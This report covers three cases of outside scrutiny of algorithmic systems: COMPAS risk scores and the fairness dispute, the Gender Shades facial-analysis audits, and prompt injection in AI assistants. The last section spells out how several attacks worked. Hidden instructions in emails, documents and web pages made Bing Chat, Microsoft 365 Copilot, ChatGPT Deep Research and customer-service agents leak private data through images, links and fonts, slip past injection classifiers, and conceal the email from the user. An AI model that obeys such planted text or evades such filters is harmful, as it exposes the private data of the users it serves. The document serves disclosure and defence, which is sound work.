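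*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the data set included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error also changes the share of higher-risk ratings that proved right, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica had based its charge of bias.

### What Northpointe meant by fair

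Northpointe, now called equivant, told ProPublica before publication that it did not accept the results. In its formal reply, which equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarizes, the company said the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the two groups' different rates of reoffending.

The company judged COMPAS by whether a given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants. COMPAS did well by that standard, even in ProPublica's table, where higher-risk ratings proved right 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. The standard suits a judge, who sees the score and has to guess what the defendant will do. If a 7 meant a lower risk for Black defendants than for white ones, judges would have to read the same number differently depending on race.

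ProPublica's test measures the chance that a defendant who will not commit another crime gets a bad score. In Broward, that chance was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to show that the two tests conflict. She confirmed that COMPAS roughly passed Northpointe's. She then showed that any score that passes it must produce unequal errors when the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof is one equation:

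FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The equation follows from these definitions, so it applies to any score and also to a judge's intuitive predictions.

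Suppose that 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend, and that the score gives this label to 70% of reoffenders. In a group of 1,000 people, half of whom will reoffend, 350 of the 500 reoffenders are labeled high-risk. Those 350 are 60% of everyone with the label, so about 233 people who will not reoffend also have it. The false positive rate is therefore 233 out of 500, or about 46.7%.

In a second group of 1,000 people, 30% will reoffend. The score correctly labels 210 of those 300 people high-risk and wrongly labels 140 others. Because 700 people in this group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is only 20%. The score is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk if they belong to the first group.

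A company could equalize one kind of error by accepting a larger gap in the other. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its labels 60% reliable would mean missing 70% of that group's reoffenders. The company cannot equalize both kinds of error unless it gives up equal reliability, the score predicts perfectly, or the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

The difference in reoffending rates explains most of what ProPublica found. Lowering the rate in the equation from Black defendants' 51% to white defendants' 39%, while keeping the other figures for Black defendants, reduces the false positive rate from 45% to about 27%. The actual false positive rate for white defendants was 23%.

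Northpointe's defense has a weak point, however, because p measures arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the measured difference in reoffending is a difference in policing. COMPAS would then be accurately predicting arrests, and its equal reliability would be weak evidence of who is dangerous. ProPublica's figures use the same arrests, so they cannot show how large this effect is.

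The result can still cause harm even if it has a mathematical explanation. Chouldechova calculated what would happen if a high-risk label added one year to a sentence. Given the gap in Broward's false positive rates, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would receive sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants in the same position. She described fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so someone has to decide whether a score that means the same thing for everyone justifies those extra months.

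### The Loomis ruling

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a stolen car and evading the police. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, plus two and a half for violating his parole. Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that using the scores denied him due process, partly because Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge how it had calculated them.

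On July 13, 2016, seven weeks after the investigation appeared, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Judges could go on using COMPAS, but a score could not determine how severe a sentence was or whether someone went to prison, and it could not be the deciding factor in whether a defendant could live safely under supervision. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score also had to carry four warnings:

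- Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret.
- Nobody has yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

ProPublica influenced the ruling, but probably not much. The court cited the investigation in discussing the missing Wisconsin study and described its findings on race, adding that Northpointe disputed them. But Loomis had brought his challenge long before, and the court heard arguments in April, a month before publication. The first warning came from Loomis's complaint, and the court could draw on older research for the third and fourth. The limit on sentence severity was already in the corrections department's instructions. At most, ProPublica made the warning about race more likely or more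 pointed.

Other parts of the timeline also count against a larger effect. Wisconsin had stopped putting COMPAS scores in presentence reports while the case was pending, before the investigation came out. In January 2016, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections had also sent staff a notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), about adjusting the score to the local population.

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the opinion's detail but doubted that judges could follow it. That July, he told ProPublica that a high score will still make the minimum sentence much less likely, whatever the warnings say. An earlier Wisconsin case supports him. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defense had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw his scores, called them "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. On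 appeal, a public defender had Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testify that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge, who learned of the tool's limits from this testimony rather than a printed warning, cut the term to 18 months in 2013 and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

### Why the buyers kept it

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, used the ruling as advertising. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* is subtitled "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", which is accurate but incomplete. Counties that bought COMPAS had run some risk that a court would forbid its use at sentencing. The ruling gave counties, at least those in Wisconsin, instructions for using the score lawfully.

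Unhappy customers had pushed Microsoft to change, but the people harmed by COMPAS's false positives were defendants, who could not choose another supplier. Northpointe's customers were sheriffs, corrections departments and courts, and they had reasons to like the product. Broward's jails were often more than 85% full, and the county wanted to know whom it could release. Wisconsin's corrections department responded to news reports with a fact sheet, *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, that stressed its commitment to these practices. In February 2017 the Michigan Department of Corrections (2017) issued a long manual on using COMPAS in presentence reports.

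These buyers had a reason to use scores despite the evidence. Without a score, a judge relies on intuition, which can also be biased and is harder to audit. The Wisconsin court made this point, and later experiments give it some support. Scientific American described tests by a researcher named Goel and his team in which algorithms, including COMPAS, predicted reoffending more accurately than people did. Greater accuracy does not answer the complaint about unequal errors, but it weakens the case for dropping scores altogether.

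Courts are also poorly suited to deciding which kind of fairness matters. Loomis's case depended on whether he had been sentenced on accurate information and could contest it, and neither condition requires equal error rates across races. The justices said they could not judge whether the studies for or against COMPAS were scientifically reliable. The warnings let them acknowledge the dispute without deciding it. In the Gender Shades audit of facial analysis software, by contrast, companies could reduce errors for one group without making the product worse for another.

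Northpointe eventually revised COMPAS. equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* presents a shorter version, COMPAS-R Core, in which the weight of each question is clear and easy to explain. This addresses the secrecy that ProPublica and Loomis had complained about, but the company credits customer requests and mentions neither ProPublica nor Loomis. The courts and agencies that asked for transparency may have done so because of the controversy, but the company's account doesn't show this. The account also doesn't describe any attempt to narrow the gap in error rates. Later in 2016, ProPublica reported that one researcher thought a modest change to the formula could reduce the number of Black defendants it wrongly rated as risky.

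The investigation had its clearest effect on research. ProPublica published its data and calculations, so anyone could test its claims without filing another records request. Chouldechova built her proof around this material, which also made the 2019 correction possible. Two other groups reached closely related results at about the same time. Before the investigation, researchers studying COMPAS had mostly measured its accuracy for each race. Afterwards, a researcher who called a score fair had to specify which definition of fairness it met and which it failed.

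### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS remains in heavy use. In the year to June 2025, Wisconsin spent $1,156,321 on Northpointe's software and completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). The state uses the results to help decide how closely to supervise people on probation or parole, how to respond when they break the rules and which programs prisoners enter. It also uses the software to support presentence investigations. In 2012, Jared Hoy, an official who later became the department's secretary, described the system to colleagues as a "giant correctional pinball machine", with scores available at every decision point.

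Criminal justice agencies in all 50 states and the District of Columbia use similar tools, according to *Using Risk/Needs Assessments in Reentry Services* (Stein, Pranschke and Pasternack, 2023). Some legislatures have begun to ask for evidence. A 2024 Nebraska law required the state to study the tools its prisons, parole board and probation service use, and Welch did that study for the corrections department in *Risk Assessment Study* (2025).

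Michigan is moving to scores that update continuously. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reported that the state planned to begin a trial of a new prisoner classification system on December 1, 2026. The state developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit whose corrections software uses AI. Classification affects how freely prisoners can move and whether they can take classes or job training. The corrections department expects the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the old one, but its announcement did not explain how it calculated that figure.

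## Facial analysis and the Gender Shades audit

In 2018, two researchers showed that facial analysis software from three companies often mistook dark-skinned women for men. The companies could not defend these errors by pointing to a different definition of fairness, as Northpointe could with COMPAS. Within seven months of hearing about the results, all three had released better versions. A second study then repeated the test and added two more companies.

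### A test set of parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini came across the problem as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, while building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. The commercial software that tracked their faces worked poorly on darker-skinned users. She then submitted photos of herself to several commercial programs. Some detected no face, and the others got her gender wrong, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

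Face software does several jobs, and the differences between them were later central to a dispute with Amazon. Detection finds a face in a picture. Classification assigns the face to a category, such as a gender or an age group. Recognition either checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks, or searches a collection of pictures for a match, as when the police have a photo of a suspect. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, then a graduate student at Stanford, tested gender classification, which was easy to score because there were only two possible answers.

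The usual test sets included too few darker-skinned women to reveal the problem. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could misclassify all of those women and still be right about more than 95% of the people in the set. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and Nordic populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin color. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

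The researchers labeled skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category vary widely in appearance. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to judge how skin reacts to the sun. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI. A dermatologist made the final decision on each face's skin type. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so an error of one step on the scale usually didn't change a face's group. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance. They record how people are perceived and, like the products, have no category for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

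In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Developers could pay to send pictures to these services and get labels back, so the researchers needed only a customer's access. None of the companies reported in its documentation how accurate its product was on existing gender benchmarks.

| Share of faces labeled with the wrong gender, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
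|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A company that quoted only the first row could have called its product roughly 90% accurate. But for women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

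Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the Nordic ones. They found the same pattern in South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The subset is small, with 91 lighter-skinned people, and the researchers did not conclude that skin color alone was responsible. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training images.

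### Seven weeks' notice

Buolamwini sent the paper to all three companies on December 19 or 22, 2017 (accounts differ), with the company names left out. *The New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on February 9, 2018, and she presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. The companies had about seven weeks' notice before the article, much as they would have under coordinated disclosure of a software flaw.

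MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* quotes a long, friendly reply from IBM, which said the company had been working for nine months on a more accurate service with different training data. That puts the start around May 2017, while Buolamwini and Gebru were still testing and some seven months before they wrote to IBM. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT that the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", but that IBM had taken up the questions Buolamwini raised, including her benchmark. So the audit probably did not start IBM's project, though it seems to have influenced how the company tested the result. Quartz wrote at the time that IBM had put together a similar set of faces and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women.

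In a shorter statement, Microsoft said that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. On June 26, 2018, it announced that it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Its engineers had expanded the training and testing data, collected more data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The announcement referred to "recent concerns" about commercial products and linked to the Gender Shades project, so it came closer to crediting the audit than IBM did.

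By the time the paper appeared, Microsoft also employed one of its critics. Gebru had done the work at Stanford but was now at Microsoft Research in New York. The announcement credits advice from Hanna Wallach, a fairness researcher at the same lab. Some of the pressure on the product team may therefore have come from colleagues, and a company without such researchers might have responded more slowly.

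As far as published accounts show, Megvii never answered Buolamwini's letter, and it did not immediately reply to Quartz. It released a new version of Face++ one day after Microsoft released an update to its own software.

### The second test

On August 21, 2018, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji ran the same portraits through the current versions of the three products. They also tested Amazon's Rekognition and the product from Kairos, a small American company. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported large improvements at the companies named in the first study.

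| Error rate for darker-skinned women | Named in 2018 | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% |

The three named companies cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, without an increase in errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

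IBM's 17.0% error rate is nearly five times the figure the company had reported. IBM counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, using whichever label had the higher score. Neither method is wrong, but IBM's makes the product look more accurate if the software is often unsure about the people it serves worst. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. Leaving out uncertain answers would therefore have removed many of those women from the count.

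Both audits left out faces that the software failed to detect, so they may understate how badly the products worked for some people. Such failures first led Buolamwini to the subject.

### How much of the improvement came from being named

The second test is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances, rather than a researcher, sort subjects into treated and untreated groups. The publicity covered three companies but not Amazon or Kairos, which were in the same business. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos had error rates for darker-skinned women in the same range as the named companies' rates 15 months earlier. If general progress in the technology explained the improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

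Amazon's and Kairos's products may have improved too, but nobody had tested them in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could draw no conclusion about how fast these products had been improving. By a rough calculation, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% for darker-skinned women, close to random guessing, to improve by as many points as IBM, which improved least of the companies named in the original audit. That is unlikely for a product already on sale from a company of Amazon's size. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is more plausible.

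The comparison group was also very small, with only two companies, and the researchers did not pick them at random. They added Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study. The founder of Kairos had written that the issue resonated with him as a minority founder, so his company knew about the problem, yet it still had a 22.5% error rate six months after newspapers reported it. Being named may push a company harder than knowing about a problem does, or a small company may need longer to collect new data. Kairos's error rate was also only 5.5 percentage points higher than IBM's, so the difference between named and unnamed companies is less clear than the averages suggest.

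The companies might also have tuned their products to the test. Raji and Buolamwini said they had not given the benchmark to any company or released it before the second test. But the 2018 paper explained how to rebuild it from portraits on parliamentary websites, and IBM had done roughly that. A product trained on official portraits of politicians might do well on similar portraits without improving on blurry snapshots. Testing the same products on new faces would have settled this, and Raji and Buolamwini listed it as future work.

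The evidence that the audit had an effect is strongest for Microsoft, which cited it, made specific changes and then scored almost perfectly on the second test. IBM had started making changes before it heard from the researchers, and it improved least. Megvii's Face++ improved most, but the company gave no explanation, at least in English. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several rivals at once gives each a reason to keep up with the others. Megvii's release came the day after Microsoft's, which fits that idea but is weak evidence for it.

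To fix the problem, IBM assembled a more varied set of training pictures, called Diversity in Faces, from photographs that people had posted on the website Flickr under permissive licenses. Those people had never agreed to the use of their photographs in facial recognition.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the findings. Buolamwini had emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). When the second study came out in January 2019, Matt Wood, the head of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called it misleading. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* gives his reasons.

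Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition's facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender or whether someone is smiling, and customers mostly use it to sort pictures. The police use facial recognition, a separate feature with different technology and training data. WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias* reported Buolamwini's reply that a company whose product is biased on one task with human faces is unlikely to have other face products that are completely free of bias. Wood was right that a wrong gender label does not identify anybody as a suspect. But this distinction was not evidence that recognition was fair, and it was no excuse for errors in the analysis feature, which Amazon also sold and which had mislabeled 31% of darker-skinned women.

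Wood also complained that the study did not state its confidence threshold. Amazon recommended that police act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. IBM's figures show that a threshold can change the result a great deal, but it helps only if customers use it. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a Rekognition customer, said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported this remark and the office's later clarification that it used matches only as leads and left decisions to officers.

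The version the researchers tested was out of date by then, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new one. The update came after her email to Bezos and before the study publicly named Amazon, which is some evidence against the view that the company ignored her. Wood described it as a routine update, and nothing published shows whether Buolamwini's warning played any part.

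AWS had run its own test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant differences in accuracy. It had also searched for matches to parliamentary portraits among a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence. As Buolamwini pointed out, Amazon gave too little information about its images for others to check these results. Amazon had also grouped people by ethnicity. Because "African American" covers a wide range of skin tones, a product could do well on that group as a whole and badly on its darkest-skinned members.

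Other specialists, including some at Amazon's competitors, sided with the researchers. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* also quoted Buolamwini as saying that Amazon was "in a losing battle with the truth".

Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a much larger study of recognition itself, covering 189 algorithms. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women regularly had the highest rates of false matches. The results support Buolamwini's suspicion that the problem extended beyond gender labels, but they do not prove her right about Rekognition, which Wood had said could not be downloaded for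 testing outside Amazon's systems. The repairs of 2018 are also not evidence that facial recognition had become fair, because those companies had improved a different task.

### June 2020 and the end of police sales

Buolamwini had always wanted more than better accuracy. She argued that even flawless software could be abused, and in May 2019 she asked Congress to halt police adoption of facial recognition until there were rules for it. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she also told the committee that the updated products still worked best on lighter-skinned men and worst on women of color. She noted that a gap of a few percentage points affects a great many people when a product analyzes millions of faces.

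By then the campaign against police use of facial recognition was well under way. San Francisco had just banned the technology, and civil rights groups, members of the Congressional Black Caucus, and some Amazon shareholders and employees had objected to Amazon's sales of it. The companies had not given in. In early 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked for regulation but said that a sweeping ban on government use "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect".

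In June 2020, as protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, IBM shut down its facial recognition service and left the market. Within days, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a federal law to govern it.

The protests explain the timing far better than the audit does. More than two years had passed since the first study, and no new finding about these products had appeared that month. Microsoft's remaining gap on gender classification was by then about 1.5 percentage points, so a company that cared only about the audited error had little reason to stop selling. Megvii, which the audit had named alongside IBM and Microsoft, made no similar commitment. As a Chinese company, it had different customers and did not face the protests.

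The audits and the campaign around them probably help explain why companies gave up this particular product. The protests were about policing in general, and companies could have responded with donations and statements. But when the protests began, companies already faced a specific demand backed by published numbers. Amazon's shareholders had cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition to police. Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to the FBI and other agencies, and civil rights groups had cited it in a letter to Axon, which makes police equipment.

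### Whether the limits lasted

Microsoft went further in 2022, when it announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, age, emotional state, smiles, hair and makeup. It planned to retire gender classification, the feature Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, in 2023. Microsoft had largely fixed that feature four years earlier, so accuracy on their benchmark is very unlikely to have been the reason. The company was no longer considering only how well software can guess a person's gender, but whether a general-purpose product should do so.

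Nobody can retest the Microsoft and IBM products to see whether the improvements of 2018 held, because Microsoft has removed that feature and IBM has closed its service. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the original benchmark's makers no longer provide it because European privacy law now protects many of the portraits. The League, which Buolamwini founded, released the products' original outputs instead.

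The limits on police sales outlasted the 2020 protests, but they are narrower than headlines at the time suggested. In May 2021, Amazon extended its one-year pause until further notice. The pause applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, not to other uses. In early 2024, a US Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project, then in its first stage, that would use Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. Microsoft tightened its rules that spring, barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

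IBM's exit from facial recognition has the largest exception. The League lists the company on its anniversary page as no longer producing facial recognition or analysis software. Yet by 2023 IBM had a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a biometrics system that was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise, which had covered "general purpose" software and mass surveillance.

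These companies' promises could not bind their competitors. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The software came from a supplier that neither audit had tested.

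## Prompt injection: a reported flaw with no complete fix

The companies in the Gender Shades audit could lower their error rates by retraining their software on more varied faces, but nobody has found a comparable fix for prompt injection. In this attack, someone places text in an email, web page or file, and an AI system that reads it follows the text as if the user had written it. Outside researchers have reported such attacks since 2022. Companies have blocked many of the attacks researchers showed them, but their products still can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions in a document.

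### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the system has looked up as one stream of text. It builds its answer by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace prompt injection to this design, because any part of the stream can act as an instruction. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order, the model may follow that order. Developers label the source of each piece of text and train the model to put the user first, but training only makes it likely to do so.

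SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and programmers know how to solve it. An attacker types a database command into a form, such as a login page, and a badly written program runs the command. The programmer can remove that flaw completely by correcting the faulty line so that it sends the form's contents to the database separately, as data, which the database never treats as a command.

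A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Reddy and Gujral recommend putting markers around outside text and telling the model to ignore any instructions between them, but the markers and the warning are also text that the model has to interpret. Filters that look for suspicious wording also help, but an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

### From a translation trick to stolen data

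On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on Twitter. He asked it to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, and the model followed it. He also tried warning the model in advance that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He was amused at first. By the end of the week, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no idea how to reliably beat this one.

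Goodside attacked his own session, so he could harm nobody else. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its rules. The victim is an ordinary user who asks an assistant to read something a stranger has prepared.

The same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed Microsoft how an attacker could use this to steal data from its Bing Chat. Injected text made the chatbot include an image in its answer, with private information in the image's web address. The user's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Rehberger recalls in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem. Fixes for Claude, Google's Bard, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT soon followed. These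 fixes applied to the images, and injection remained possible.

### Rehberger's 2024 report

Rehberger next turned to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and other office programs. On January 17, 2024, he told the Microsoft Security Response Center that Copilot could write characters that are invisible on screen but readable by a computer. Microsoft closed the report a day later as low severity. He replied that the flaw would be serious as part of a longer attack and got no response, so on February 10 he sent a demonstration of such an attack.

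The attack began with an email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the user asked about the email, Copilot searched for other messages, such as ones with sales figures or login codes, and hid their contents in a link using invisible characters. If the user clicked the link, the contents went to the attacker.

This time Microsoft opened an internal case within three days. When Rehberger said in April that he planned to present the attack at a conference, Microsoft asked him to wait until the end of May, and he agreed. The fix was still unfinished in mid-May, but the attack had stopped working by July 2. He published it on August 24, after Microsoft had reviewed his draft. The timeline in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* also suggests that researchers may have to build a full attack before a company takes one part of it seriously.

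Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying invisible characters, stop searching for more data without the user's approval and, ideally, stop displaying links. Copilot stopped displaying links, but he couldn't tell whether Microsoft had followed the rest of his advice. When he asked for details that other companies could learn from, he got no answer. Prompt injection itself was still possible. Amazon fixed its business assistant, Amazon Q, in a similar way, according to Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024).

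### EchoLeak

Researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. In January 2025 they found that an attacker could steal a company's data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

The attack had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft used a classifier, a separate AI system, to screen incoming text for injections, but Aim worded its email as an ordinary business request to a person. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, and the email's instructions made it write sensitive details into a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in one of the standard formats.

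Aim then turned the link into an image, which the browser would load automatically. The browser blocked images from unapproved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service was on the approved list and would fetch other addresses on request, so it could send the stolen data out. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen little more than a broken image.

Microsoft took this report seriously from the start. Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, said the company called the finding "super groundbreaking" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, according to Reddy and Gujral. Aim held back its research until June 11. Gruss said the process took five months, which he considered very long for such a flaw.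 He attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

After the report, Copilot began removing the overlooked link format and embedded images from outside messages. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. The second change addresses the cause more directly, because instructions in an email can't affect Copilot if it never processes the email. But it also makes the product less useful to anyone who wants help answering a customer's message.

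In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes the attack as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. An office assistant needs the first two to do its job, so companies mostly try to restrict the third.

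### Another way out of Copilot

In the autumn of 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could display small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had blocked ordinary images in these pages, but they could still load background images and fonts from other sites. A shared Word document with hidden instructions could make Copilot find an email and send its contents to an outside site as part of a font's web address.

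He reported this on October 16. Microsoft reproduced the attack in November, paid him a bounty in December and finished the fix on March 5, 2026. The attack was at least the fourth way to get data out of a Microsoft assistant that outsiders had reported in three years.

| Reported | How the data got out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An image that the browser loaded automatically | 2023 |
| February 2024 | A link with invisible text, which the user had to click | By July 2024 |
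| January 2025 | An image loaded through a Microsoft Teams service | May 2025 |
| October 2025 | A font or background picture in a web page shown in the chat | March 2026 |

Rehberger does not fault Microsoft for focusing on the routes by which data can leave. He thinks a company can realistically enforce rules only on the system's outside communication, because no fix for injection works every time. A company can block these routes one at a time or restrict them as a group. According to Rehberger, Google and OpenAI let their assistants open a web address on their own only if it is already in a search index, which would rule out an address that an attacker had just made up to carry a stolen password. He wrote that small amounts of data can still leak, and he did not think Copilot had adopted anything similar.

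ShadowLeak, an attack reported in June 2025, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have noticed. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, in about half the time Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak.

### Customer-service agents

Companies have also put AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, in charge of customer service. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty platform Intigriti, tested several of these agents and presented the results at the 2026 DEF CON security conference. He earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, according to *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026).

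Some of the agents identified customers by an email's sender address, which an attacker can forge. An agent that received a forged email would look up the victim's account and copy the attacker in on its reply. In another attack, the attacker emailed a support inbox with instructions for the agent monitoring it on how to handle the next message from a certain service. The attacker then requested a password reset from that service, and the agent passed on the login code. De Ceukelaire also posted a comment on a company's forum about a nonexistent discount. After the agent's software indexed the forum, the agent could cite the comment to customers as company information.

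The bounties are weaker evidence about prompt injection than the total suggests. An agent that trusts a forged address has an ordinary security flaw, which a programmer can fix completely by adding a proper sender check. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not say how much of the money was for flaws of that kind. But such a flaw is dangerous when combined with prompt injection, because an attacker who has fooled the identity check can tell the agent what to do.

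De Ceukelaire's work also exposes a weakness in the common safeguard of having a person approve an agent's actions in advance. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version of its message. If the employee sees a routine request in one version while the agent reads the attacker's instructions in the other, the employee's approval offers limited protection.

### What companies changed

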